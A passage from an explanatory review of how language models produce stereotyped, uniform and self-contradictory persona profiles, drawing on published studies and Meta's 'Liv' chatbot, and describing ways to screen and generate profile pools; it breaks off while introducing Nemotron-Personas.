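# Stereotyped and self-contradictory profiles of people written by language models, and how to screen them out

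## What generated profiles are and how they go wrong

A generated profile is a description of a fictional person written wholly or partly by a language model. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Researchers and companies use generated profiles in place of people they would otherwise have to find and pay, such as survey respondents or the first users of an app. Many papers call such a profile a persona, but the same literature also uses that word for the personality a developer gives a chatbot. Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2025) had to separate the two meanings before choosing the 81 articles they reviewed in *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*.

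A user requests a profile by writing a prompt, which is text that the model continues. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as computing p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of each possible next word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) given all the words so far. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program draws one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats. A prompt for a 45-year-old farmer in Kansas therefore makes some tastes and opinions more likely than others, but the program never looks up an actual farmer. Because the draw is partly random, the same prompt can produce a different farmer each time, though the farmers may resemble one another closely.

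Most profiles combine structured attributes, which are fields with fixed values such as age, sex, region and occupation, with free text in ordinary prose. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with both. The profile describes a 27-year-old Chinese American man with a degree from Columbia, an income of $185,000 and numerical scores for five personality traits, followed by sentences about how he plays basketball, practises Mandarin and taps his feet when he concentrates. One field gives his industry as financial technology, while the job description puts him in a marketing firm. Perhaps one firm can be both, but profiles can contradict themselves where two parts describe the same fact.

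Different layers of a profile can come from different sources. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a sampling program draws a "skeleton" of attributes from census data and a language model writes the rest of the profile around it. Li and colleagues distinguish four grades by how much the model contributes. In the first, it contributes nothing. In the second, it fills in further fields from fixed lists, and in the third, it fills in fields with open answers, such as leisure preferences. In the fourth, it receives the census basics and writes the whole description freely.

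### Where profiles came from and who uses them

Designers used personas long before language models could write them. Norman (2004), in *Ad-Hoc Personas & Empathetic Focus*, defines a persona as an artificial person who helps a designer understand a product's users, and credits Alan Cooper's 1998 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* with popularizing the idea. Argyle and colleagues applied the idea to survey research. They turned the demographic answers of thousands of real survey participants into short first-person backstories, had OpenAI's GPT-3 respond as each person, and called the result a "silicon sample".

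The two uses have very different requirements. Norman was happy to invent personas in a workshop lasting a few hours, since they "only need to be realistic, not real", so long as they characterise the users as a group. A silicon sample has to accurately reflect how many people hold each opinion. Argyle and colleagues at least had backstories that described real people, but many later projects have a model invent the people and a model answer for them. A language model that answers survey questions as the person in a profile is called a synthetic respondent.

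Generated profiles are now used for more than simulating surveys, and the collections have grown very large. *MatrAIx* (2026) presents 8.3 billion profile records, about one for every person alive, for simulating questionnaires and testing chatbots, websites and apps. In user research, Amin and colleagues found generated personas in product development, marketing, education and healthcare; to help design accessible technology, one project built chatbots that represent children with disabilities.

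Developers also need fictional people to test AI systems. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that monitor applications over long periods, fills ten simulated applications with 100 invented users, because an email program without emails or contacts would be a poor simulation. The last major use is training data. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) traces this use to PersonaHub, a project whose developers showed that a billion varied personas can make machine-written training text more varied. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) points out that personas now shape the data and feedback developers use to build new models. A stereotype in a profile can therefore end up in the next model's training.

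### A faulty profile

Here is a short invented profile, fields first.

> Name: Ruth Halvorsen. Age: 71. Sex: female. Region: Minnesota. Marital status: never married. Occupation: full-time university student (physics).
>
> Ruth is in the second year of her degree and likes the laboratory work best. Like everyone her age, she finds her phone baffling, so her grandson sends her messages for her. She has lived alone since her husband died in 2019.

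The sentence about the phone is a stereotype. Stereotyping means giving a person traits because of their group, or giving a group's members the same traits more often than real members have them. Many real 71-year-olds struggle with their phones, so a profile can include that trait without being faulty. The problem here is the phrase "like everyone her age", which gives Ruth's group as the only reason for the trait. A caricature is a profile that exaggerates a group's supposed traits and includes little else to identify the person. Ruth's profile would be a caricature if the rest of it were mostly about knitting and forgetting names.

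A contradiction is a pair of statements in one profile that cannot both be true. This profile contains one, because it says that the woman never married and that she lost her husband. Neither statement is odd alone, and one is in the fields while the other is in the prose, so a reader who checks the fields and prose separately will miss it. The grandson doesn't contradict anything, since people who never marry can have children and grandchildren.

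Ruth is also a full-time physics undergraduate at 71. Few full-time undergraduates are that old, but some are, so this is an unusual combination, meaning attributes that rarely occur together but can. In this one respect, Ruth is also a counter-stereotypical profile, one whose traits run against what people commonly expect of the group. The two ideas overlap, but a Welsh-speaking beekeeper who collects Korean stamps is very unusual without contradicting any stereotype.

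A hurried reader can confuse a contradiction with an unusual combination of traits, because in both cases something seems not to fit. Two traits contradict each other only if no real person could have both. Otherwise, the question is how many people do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) study "incongruous personas", in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Using a US survey by the Pew Research Center, they calculated that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly tied to the other side.

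Suppose someone tries to remove contradictions from a pool of political profiles that matches the public by discarding every liberal or conservative who holds a belief from the wrong list. This would discard nearly half of the profiles, all of them faultless, and leave people who are more uniformly liberal or conservative than real ones are. Discarding a faultless profile is a false rejection, and false rejections of this kind are especially damaging because they all make the pool more stereotyped.

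Some cases are borderline. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. That is close to impossible, but crushing debts or a ruinous divorce might explain it. A profile that includes such an explanation is worth keeping. Without one, whoever checks the profiles has to decide whether to keep cases like this and apply that decision consistently.

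### Faults that only a pool shows

The pool is all the profiles generated for one purpose, before anybody rejects any. Some faults are visible only in the pool as a whole. If it contains a thousand nurses and all of them are women, that is a fault, even though no single profile contains an error that a reader could mark. Similarly, the young data analyst who practises Mandarin is plausible on his own, but a pool in which every Chinese American was a data analyst who practised Mandarin would be absurd.

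This pattern appears in actual sets of generated profiles. Amin and colleagues cite a comparison with LinkedIn data in which 72.45% of generated technology professionals had attended elite universities, compared with 8.56% of real ones. In a separate project on addiction, 86% of the personas lived in the United States, although the prompts had not mentioned a country.

To describe such faults exactly takes two terms from statistics. The table shows an invented town of 1,000 working adults.

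| | Nurses | Other occupations | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 88 | 412 | 500 |
| Men | 12 | 488 | 500 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A marginal distribution is how often each value of one attribute occurs. The totals show two of these, one for gender (500 women and 500 men) and one for occupation (100 nurses and 900 others). The joint distribution is how often each combination of values occurs, and the four inner cells show this.

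A pool can match the town's totals for each attribute and still combine the attributes wrongly. A pool that exaggerates the link between sex and occupation might make all 100 nurses women. With 400 women and 500 men in other occupations, the totals would still match, so anyone who compared only totals would approve a pool with no male nurses. A program that ignores the link, by drawing sex and occupation independently, also preserves the totals but produces about 50 male nurses, roughly four times too many. Li and colleagues attribute their uninsured high earner to this second mistake, because census figures typically come as marginal distributions, and income drawn from one table is unrelated to insurance drawn from another.

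Why the mix matters for a survey follows from a formula that Argyle and colleagues use. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory, the kind of person who casts it. The share of the population that votes a certain way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all kinds of person: how often each kind votes that way, times how common that kind is. A pool with the wrong mix of people spoils P(B), and the total comes out wrong even if the model answers flawlessly for every one of them. A model that answers by stereotype spoils P(V | B), and no correction to the mix repairs that.

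### The case of Liv

Both faults appeared publicly in January 2025 in Liv, an AI character that Meta ran as an account on its social networks and presented as a proud Black queer mother of two. Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah questioned Liv and described the exchange in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025). When she asked about Liv's parents, it described an African American father from Georgia and a white mother of Polish and Irish descent. When she asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it listed Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's famous collard greens and fried chicken.

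Attiah found the food stereotypical. It is also out of place, because the mother in question was Polish-Irish. She could have learned to cook collard greens, so this isn't a contradiction, but it suggests that the words "African American" in the question were enough to produce the menu, regardless of the family described in the earlier reply.

Meanwhile, other users were posting conversations in which Liv came from an Italian American family or had Ethiopian and Italian roots. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, reports for Fortune that a white friend of Attiah's had received the Italian American version. Each conversation might have passed a check for contradictions on its own, but users found the conflict by comparing screenshots. When a profile omits family background, the model fills it in anew each time someone asks.

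The evidence consists of users' screenshots and Attiah's account, and Meta did not respond to NPR's questions. Attiah rightly warned against taking Liv's statements about who had built it and why its backstory changed at face value, since a chatbot's explanation of its own origins is also generated text. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, reported for CNN that Meta deleted several of its AI accounts after users began to post about them. A spokeswoman called the accounts part of an early experiment and said that Meta was removing them to fix a bug that kept people from blocking them.

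### Who can come to harm

Generated profiles most directly harm the groups they describe. Amin and colleagues found concern about bias and misrepresentation in 17 of the 46 articles that discussed ethics. In one example, the model presents people with physical disabilities chiefly as being "in wheelchairs". A designer who works from that profile will provide a ramp but may never think about someone who cannot grip a mouse. Profiles can also be wrong in a flattering way, as when the addiction profiles made their subjects' lives look unrealistically positive, which does not help anyone planning treatment.

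Generated profiles also affect people who appear in none of them, when someone bases a decision on a profile. Li and colleagues imagine a car manufacturer misled by simulated customers with a hidden preference for electric cars. The stakes are higher for public decisions, because polls are one of the ways leaders learn what hardships people face. Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew Research Center's work on survey methods, says in its *Q&A* on the future of polling that some companies now ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking the public, and that studies have found such estimates to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. If the simulated public is too uniform, it leaves out people who don't fit the model's stereotype of their group. Smith and five colleagues at Pew report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that synthetic surveys err most for certain subgroups,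 including Republicans and Black adults. Such errors may go unnoticed, since 37 of the 81 articles that Amin and colleagues reviewed gave no clear account of how the personas were evaluated.

### The order of work

Screening, or down-selection, means choosing or rejecting profiles from a pool by stated criteria before use. It begins with generating the pool, which should be larger than the final set because some profiles will be rejected. Self-contradictory profiles are rejected first, because a profile that cannot describe anyone is useless and a reader can usually find the contradiction from the profile alone.

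The next step is to reject stereotyped profiles, which takes more judgement. Either a person or a model judge (a language model that rates or rejects another model's output) can do this. Someone then has to compare the whole pool of remaining profiles with reference data, meaning census, survey or administrative figures on real people. This check has to come after the rejections because each rejection changes the mix of profiles. If a screen wrongly discarded every elderly student, the error would not show in any remaining profile, only in the absence of elderly students from the pool. The last step is to ask the chosen profiles and real people the same questions and compare their answers.

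## Why models stereotype the people they describe

When users ask a language model for profiles of a 68-year-old Mexican American woman, the profiles drift towards the stereotype, even though a program that writes likely words should produce a likely woman of that description. A thousand such requests should also produce about as much variety as a thousand real women, but they don't. The stereotyping comes partly from the text that models learn from, partly from the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, and partly from the prompt.

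### What a group label brings with it

Writers tend to name a person's group when it matters to the story. Hardly anyone has written that a Hispanic accountant renewed her parking permit, though many Hispanic accountants have renewed one. The word "Hispanic" turns up instead in stories about heritage, migration or a grandmother's cooking. Two probabilities therefore come apart:

P(trait | the person belongs to the group) and P(trait | the text names the group).

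A model can learn its training text perfectly and still stereotype people if the text is a poor sample of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of Hispanic Americans would mention their grandmother's cooking when describing themselves, but 40% of the texts that call somebody Hispanic mention it. A model that has learned those texts perfectly will mention it in 40% of its profiles of Hispanic Americans.

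The model chooses each word based partly on those it has already written, so one stereotyped word also makes another more likely. After "abuela", Spanish for grandmother, the model is more likely to mention recipes and family gatherings and less likely to mention parking permits. Other facts in the prompt, such as a job, make other topics more likely, but not always enough to offset the stereotype.

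Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of a label outweighing a full description in *A Tale of Two Identities*. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer as an African American woman in her early fifties who had never married and who managed engineering projects as an executive. The model's self-description opened with her race and named resilience as one of her defining traits. A real woman with the same attributes wrote about being a single parent of five, volunteering as a patient advocate and spending too much time in doctors' offices. Her answer, as the paper quotes it, does not mention race.

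### The outsider's view

People outside a group write much of the text that names it. A blind woman posting about interest rates rarely mentions that she is blind, so a model cannot learn from her post how blind women write about the subject. When a text does call someone blind, its author may well be sighted. As a result, a model speaking as a member of a group gives an outsider's idea of that member, which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) call misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants*.

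They tested this with 3,200 human participants and 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some human answers came from members of a group speaking for themselves, and others from people imitating a group they did not belong to. Four models then answered the same questions in the role of each identity, 100 times per question. Answering questions is a different task from writing a whole profile, but the model works from a label in both.

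Wang and colleagues removed explicit identity words from all the answers and measured whether the models' answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. They used six measures, each based on wording, meaning or an answer's position on a five-point scale. Across four models, this gave 24 comparisons for the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America today, and 48 for a pair of political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

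| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---:|---:|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models also leaned towards outsiders for women (26 of 48) and for Generation Z (27 of 48). The comparisons overlap heavily because they apply six measures to the same answers, so 23 of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. The effect also depended on the task. When people and models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote one more positively, identity made little difference to the responses of either group, and Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal.

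One of GPT-4's answers illustrates the outsider's view. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A person with impaired vision has little reason to bring up eyesight when discussing border policy, but a sighted person imitating them might focus on it.

White people top the first column, which prejudice against minorities alone would not explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race because it is treated as the norm, so text that calls a person White often comes from somebody else. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision, though for a different reason. Outsiders can also be wrong about what a group wants. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and caretakers may press for medical treatment while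 autistic people themselves ask for accommodation and less stigma. A profile that repeats the relatives' priorities could lead a designer to build the wrong product.

Models may also resemble outsiders because they have only a label to go on, like a sighted person imitating a blind one. Both may fall back on clichés for that reason, whoever wrote the training text. Wang and colleagues ran a relevant test in which they replaced labels with names. Online text often carries its author's name, so "Darnell Pierre" should lead a model towards what Black men write, while "a Black man" should lead it towards what people write about them. For Black men and women, names usually brought the answers closer to those of insiders but did not close the gap. Llama-2's answers as Black men were an exception, and names helped less for White people. The improvement is what we would expect if the stereotypes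 came from text written by outsiders. However, replacing the label with a name also removes the cue that race is the point of the exercise, so the test does not settle which explanation is right.

### Too little variety

Models also portray members of a group as too similar to one another. Wang and colleagues call this flattening, and it was their most consistent result. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than real members of the group. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points of a five-point scale. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described the same difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One real participant, who used both he/him and they/them, called the matter "a bit complicated".

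During training, a model receives a penalty of −log p for each word of real text, where p is the probability it had given to that word. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60% of writers say one thing and 40% another, the best prediction is 60/40, and a program that draws at random from it will produce both opinions in the right proportion. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty causes flattening because it rewards the more likely answer and discourages a wide range of answers, but it can be at best part of the cause. The text that names a group may already be more uniform than the group, for the reasons given above, and a second round of training can narrow the model's range of answers further.

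That second round turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. Developers first train it on curated examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then adjust it towards the answers that raters prefer (preference optimization). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows this process through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from every stage. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the training data. The loss was in the model itself and did not come from writing out reasoning before an answer, so a user cannot expect to recover the variety by switching the reasoning off.

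Using a larger model does not necessarily make the text more varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger Qwen and Llama base models wrote more varied text than smaller ones, but that after assistant training the smaller models wrote the more varied text. Training on more examples reduced the variety further. The paper's explanation is that larger models can fit the assistant examples more closely.

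Raters' preferences can also push models towards conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters prefer answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on these preferences would therefore favour the conventional answer even if they were measured perfectly. However, assistant training did not always make models less varied in the paper's own experiments. Depending on the model and the data, supervised fine-tuning left some models more varied than the human text they were meant to match. Further fine-tuning brought variety closer to that of the human text, whether it had been too low or too high.

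These three papers measure variety in general, not in descriptions of people, so the link to stereotyping is an inference, but simple arithmetic supports it. In the earlier example of invented Hispanic profiles, suppose a base model makes the grandmother's cooking the main theme of 40% of the profiles, and a job, a sport and a pet the main themes of 20% each. If assistant training in effect squared these shares and rescaled them to total 100%, the cooking would rise to 57% and the others would fall to 14% each. Training of this kind can strengthen a stereotype without teaching the model anything new about the group, as long as the stereotype was already the most common theme.

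Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the program's draws are, is only a partial remedy. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Squaring the probabilities corresponds to a temperature of one half, while temperatures above 1 make them more even. If themes behaved like single words, a temperature of 1.4 would bring cooking back from 57% to about 47%. In real text, however, the setting also lifts every other improbable word, including the nonsensical ones. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-4 to 1.4, it began to produce gibberish. Its answers matched people's on a count of unusual words only at that setting, and they still fell short on the other measures of variety.

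### Prompts that name only a group

The remaining cause is the prompt, which the user controls. A prompt such as "describe an Asian woman" contains only group labels, so the model has nothing else to base the person on.

People sometimes ask a model for demographic variety when any kind of variety would do, for example when collecting reactions to a new app. Wang and colleagues tested whether this requires group labels. In one task, each model commented on a post by a friend who was moving to a new planet. GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis" when writing as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when writing as a White man. Short invented biographies, with details such as a cat named George, gave the widest range of answers on three of the four models. On the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. No model needed a sensitive demographic label to reach its widest range.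 A designer collecting ideas can therefore leave these labels out, but a survey researcher whose pool has to match the population by race still has to specify race.

*A Tale of Two Identities* tests, among other things, whether adding other facts about the person fixes the problem. The published version, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), compares models with 126 American adults recruited online. Each participant answered six open questions, including "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day". The researchers told participants the study was about how people express their identities, and asked them not to use AI tools. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as fictional counterparts of each participant. For each participant, each model received four prompts, which ranged from race alone to race, age, gender, occupation, nationality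 and relationship status. This produced 1,512 profiles.

The researchers looked for words that distinguished each group's profiles from those of White people. For Black profiles these included "atlanta", "resilience", "jazz" and "uplift", for Asian profiles "immigrant" and "kimchi", for Hispanic profiles "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz" (rice), and for American Indian profiles "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom". The White profiles also had clichés, such as "midwest", "hiking" and "honesty", but these were less about race. Among real participants, the distinguishing words included "skills", "analytical" and "career" for Black people and "technical", "science" and "god" for Hispanic people. Some of the words that distinguished real Asian participants were also stereotypical, such as "math" and "anime".

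Longer prompts only partly changed the vocabulary. With the full set of attributes, the preprint by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues lists "bakery", "clients", "advisor" and "editor" among the distinctive words of White profiles, so the extra facts did reach the text. The list for Black profiles still consisted of words like "black", "african", "community", "hustle" and "resilience". Variety improved slightly. On a score of how much the texts about one group differ in meaning, the models rose from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with every attribute, while the human texts scored 1.910. Fuller prompts closed about a third of the gap, and part of that gain may only reflect different ages and jobs repeated from the prompt.

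The table shows the results by group. The variety scores come from prompts that gave only the person's race. For the positivity scores, the researchers used RoBERTa, a language model, to rate each text from −1 to +1.

| Group | Participants | Variety: models | Variety: people | Positivity: models | Positivity: people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 28 | 1.388 | 1.878 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 22 | 1.101 | 1.905 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
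| Asian | 26 | 1.110 | 1.857 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 21 | 1.190 | 1.974 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| White | 23 | 1.684 | 1.917 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Hispanic participants wrote the most varied texts of any group, yet the models' Hispanic profiles were among the most alike. White profiles came closest to human variety. (The formula in the paper cannot yield averages much above 1, so the published scores must include some further scaling, and only the comparisons between them mean anything.)

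Some features of the study probably widen the gap between models and people. The prompt told the models that the text "must reflect your persona strongly", but nobody told the human participants to emphasize being Black or Asian. A model given that instruction and little information besides a race will emphasize the race. The researchers also removed 15 people whose answers a detector had flagged as machine-written. They had good reason to, but this also excludes any real person who happens to write like a model. Neither point explains why the models followed the same instruction so differently for White profiles.

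### Flattering stereotypes

The positivity columns show that the models described every group more cheerfully than its members described themselves, a kind of stereotype that many checks miss. The difference was largest for Hispanic profiles, at 0.81 against 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias" and connect it with minority groups in particular, but their figures only partly support that connection. The gap for White profiles (0.18) was about the same as for American Indian profiles and more than twice the gap for Asian profiles. Some of the excess cheerfulness is evidently general, but Black and Hispanic profiles have more of it.

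People often check generated text by searching for insults, slurs and hostile statements, or by rejecting whatever a program rates as negative. Words such as "resilient" and "vibrant" pass both tests. Filtering out negative text could even make a pool of profiles worse. Between the real woman with five children and an impaired immune system and the generated engineer who had learned "to stand strong in the face of adversity", the filter would probably discard the woman's description because she wrote about illness, even though it is more lifelike.

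The praise may also imply something false. If a profile describes a Black patient as resilient, a reader planning a health service may conclude that she copes and needs less help. The models give this trait to Black profiles far more often than to White ones. A reader can discover this only by comparing the groups, because the description is not hostile and may well be true of an individual patient.

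### Groups that a model adds by itself

The associations between groups and traits also work in reverse, so a model given only a trait may fill in a group. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and nothing else about the person. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items, such as "Are you a worrier?", which measure extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low moods), psychoticism (which psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour) and the wish to look good. The models had to imagine a person from each of 826 sets of answers and state attributes including age, gender, race, religion and politics. The table gives the average percentages over ten runs.

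| Model | Female | Non-binary | White | Conservative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 29.2 | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 3.2 | 62.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 42.9 |

The imagined people were about 30 on average and lived mostly in large American cities. Black people made up less than 1% of every model's pool, and Amidei and colleagues found no Muslims or Jews. Most of the non-White people Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated were Asian.

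GPT-4o generated the answers by simulating students, so there is no true population to compare these figures with. But all the models received the same answers, and the share of women they produced ranged from none to nine in ten. The answers cannot explain that difference, so each model must have supplied its own default person. These defaults were stable, with most percentages moving by no more than two or three points between runs.

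Amidei and colleagues then altered the answers to give every person the highest possible psychoticism score. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o's profiles and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but barely changed in those from the Llama models and GPT-3.5. The researchers know of no studies that link high psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that a pool like this presents a minority as disordered. The questionnaire's wording may offer a milder explanation, since it includes questions about whether marriage is old-fashioned and should be abolished, and whether the person would rather go their own way than follow rules. A model may have associated those answers, rather than aggression, with being non-binary. That would still be a stereotype, and it would result in the same profiles.

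In the unaltered pools, the average shares of LGBTQ+ and non-binary people were almost the same for GPT-4o (30% and 29%) and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 3.22%). These were probably largely the same profiles, which would mean that the models almost never generated profiles of gay men or lesbians.

Most of these pools would have passed a check on personality alone, because a pool can accurately reproduce the requested trait and still be 99% White. When the models answered the questionnaire again in the role of the people they had invented, the scores stayed close to the originals. GPT-4o's profiles averaged 3.06 out of 6 for neuroticism, compared with 3.08 in the answers it started from.

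### Profiles that experts did not find stereotyped

*Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (Salminen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found little stereotyping even in profiles of people with addictions, where one might expect it. The researchers had GPT-4 write 450 profiles of people, mostly Americans, addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Four members of the research team rated the profiles, and five public health professionals rated a sample of 30 without knowing that a computer had written them. The professionals saw significantly more stereotyping than the research team did, but their average rating was still only 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4.

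The experts' comments generally agree with their scores. One praised the unique backgrounds and called a schoolteacher with an opioid addiction the opposite of a stereotype. Another would have liked more diversity in the names. A third gave some profiles high stereotype scores because they read like fiction. That is a fair complaint but a different one, so the average score combines at least two meanings of "stereotypical".

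These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. The experts rated thirty profiles, spread over five addictions, one at a time, and a female nurse with a drinking problem is a believable person. When Salminen and colleagues counted attributes across all 450 profiles, they did find occupations divided by gender. Suppose a trait belongs to 20% of a group's real members and 80% of its profiles. A reader of one profile with the trait sees nothing wrong, because one real member in five has it. A reader of thirty profiles would have to count to find that about 24 have the trait instead of six.

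The two studies also used different labels. Salminen and colleagues specified an addiction and sometimes a gender, but never a race, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put race in every prompt and asked the models to show it. Salminen and colleagues also generated their profiles in a way that favoured variety. Repeating one prompt gave them nearly identical people, so they had GPT-4 list 30 brief characters at once and then expand each one. The near-identical people may have been a technical fault, as the researchers suspected, but flattening would also produce them.

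Some real disagreement probably remains. One of GPT-4o's Black profiles in *A Tale of Two Identities* combined resilience, gospel music, social justice and natural hair care in a few sentences, and an expert could call it stereotyped without seeing a second profile. The addiction profiles seem to have been less stereotyped, perhaps because of the subject, the missing race label or the longer texts of about 380 words. The same raters would have to read both kinds of profile, singly and side by side, to show which of these made the difference. Other research is also mixed. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite Sethi and colleagues (2025), who found no significant linguistic bias in generated profiles, and Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), who found that ChatGPT portrayed socially subordinate groups as more alike than dominant ones.

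### How current the evidence is

Most of these findings come from models that developers have since replaced several times.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 (all in mid-2023) |
| Salminen and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek v2.5 (spring 2025) |
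| Amidei and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B |

None of the four tested a model released in 2026. The lack of variety seems the most likely to last, because Wang and colleagues found it in 2023 and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found it again in 2025 with different models and questions. The 2026 papers on assistant training show that variety can still shrink for the same general reasons, though they did not test this on profiles of people. The evidence for the outsider's view comes only from the 2023 models. Wang and colleagues expect it to persist in newer models as long as developers train them mainly to predict online text, in which authors rarely state who they are.

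The exact percentages are less likely to hold for other models. The five models in *The Personality Trap* did not all default to the same gender, so a newer model may well have a different default. Anyone who generates profiles with a current model has to measure the percentages again for that model.

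## Generating the pool, and how contradictions enter it

Generating a pool means deciding where the structured attributes come from, how much prose the model adds, in what order it writes that prose, and how the prompt names a person's group. A choice that prevents stereotypes can easily cause contradictions, and vice versa. A model that invents a whole person tends to choose attributes that usually go together, so it produces few impossible people but many stereotyped ones. A program that picks attributes at random produces few stereotyped people but many impossible ones.

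### Where the attributes come from

The easiest method is to let the model invent everything. The likely result is a skewed pool, like those in *The Personality Trap*, one of which was 99% White. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes data-generation software from the chip maker NVIDIA. It reports that a language model working alone failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the United States, let alone how education varies by place and sex.

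The usual alternative is to draw the attributes from published population tables before the model writes anything. Drawing each attribute separately produced too many male nurses in the earlier example, and it can also produce impossible people. Suppose another invented town has 1,000 people, of whom 180 are children under 16, 450 are married and 100 are retired. No child is married or retired. A program that draws age, marital status and work status independently gives children the same 45% chance of being married as everyone else, so about 81 of the 180 children come out married, and about 10 more come out single and retired. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* gives the more extreme example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.

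Throwing out the 91 impossible children leaves a pool of possible people that doesn't match the town. Only 89 of the remaining 909 people are children, or 10% instead of 18%, and only 45% of the adults are married, compared with 55% (450 of 820) in the town. Greco and colleagues therefore recommend building rules into the draw so that impossible values never come up, instead of discarding bad records afterwards.

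Independent draws can still be useful for testing AI systems. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) generates profiles to check whether software such as a CV screener treats groups differently. The user sets the probability of each attribute, a program draws the values, and a model then turns them into prose. If sex and occupation are unrelated in the test pool, occupation alone cannot explain why a screener scores women lower. One sample profile describes an unusual but possible person, a wealthy, conservative 22-year-old Hispanic woman who was born in Spain, lives in Africa, studied psychology and sails.

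Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues then use a model to filter out sets of attributes that are contradictory or highly improbable. Rejecting the improbable ones is risky because the model's estimates of probability reflect the stereotypes that the random draw was supposed to keep out.

The safest source is a file of individual records. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) takes whole rows from the American Community Survey, whose public files list anonymous individuals and not just totals. Each row holds one respondent's age, education, income and so on, so the combinations come from real people and appear in roughly the right proportions.

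A census file doesn't cover traits such as media literacy or distrust of institutions. To add these, Ye and colleagues used a model to extract reported relationships from 11,638 studies of human subjects, then drew the traits jointly. For each person, a program draws one number per trait from correlated bell curves. It converts each number to a percentile and looks up the value at that percentile in the trait's distribution. Someone who scores high on one trait therefore tends to score high on related ones.

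The evidence behind those correlations is the weak point. The program read only titles and abstracts, most of which give the direction of a relationship but not its strength, so a language model estimated the missing strengths. Across three prediction tasks, Ye and colleagues got strong results for belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools, but simpler methods sometimes did better for opinions on income redistribution.

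### How Nemotron-Personas works

If no file of individual records is available, a statistical model of the population can replace it. The best-documented example is Nemotron-Personas, a group of profile collections that NVIDIA publishes and uses to train its language models. By August 2026 it covered ten regions with a combined population of about 2.4 billion. NVIDIA describes four stages in generating the profiles.

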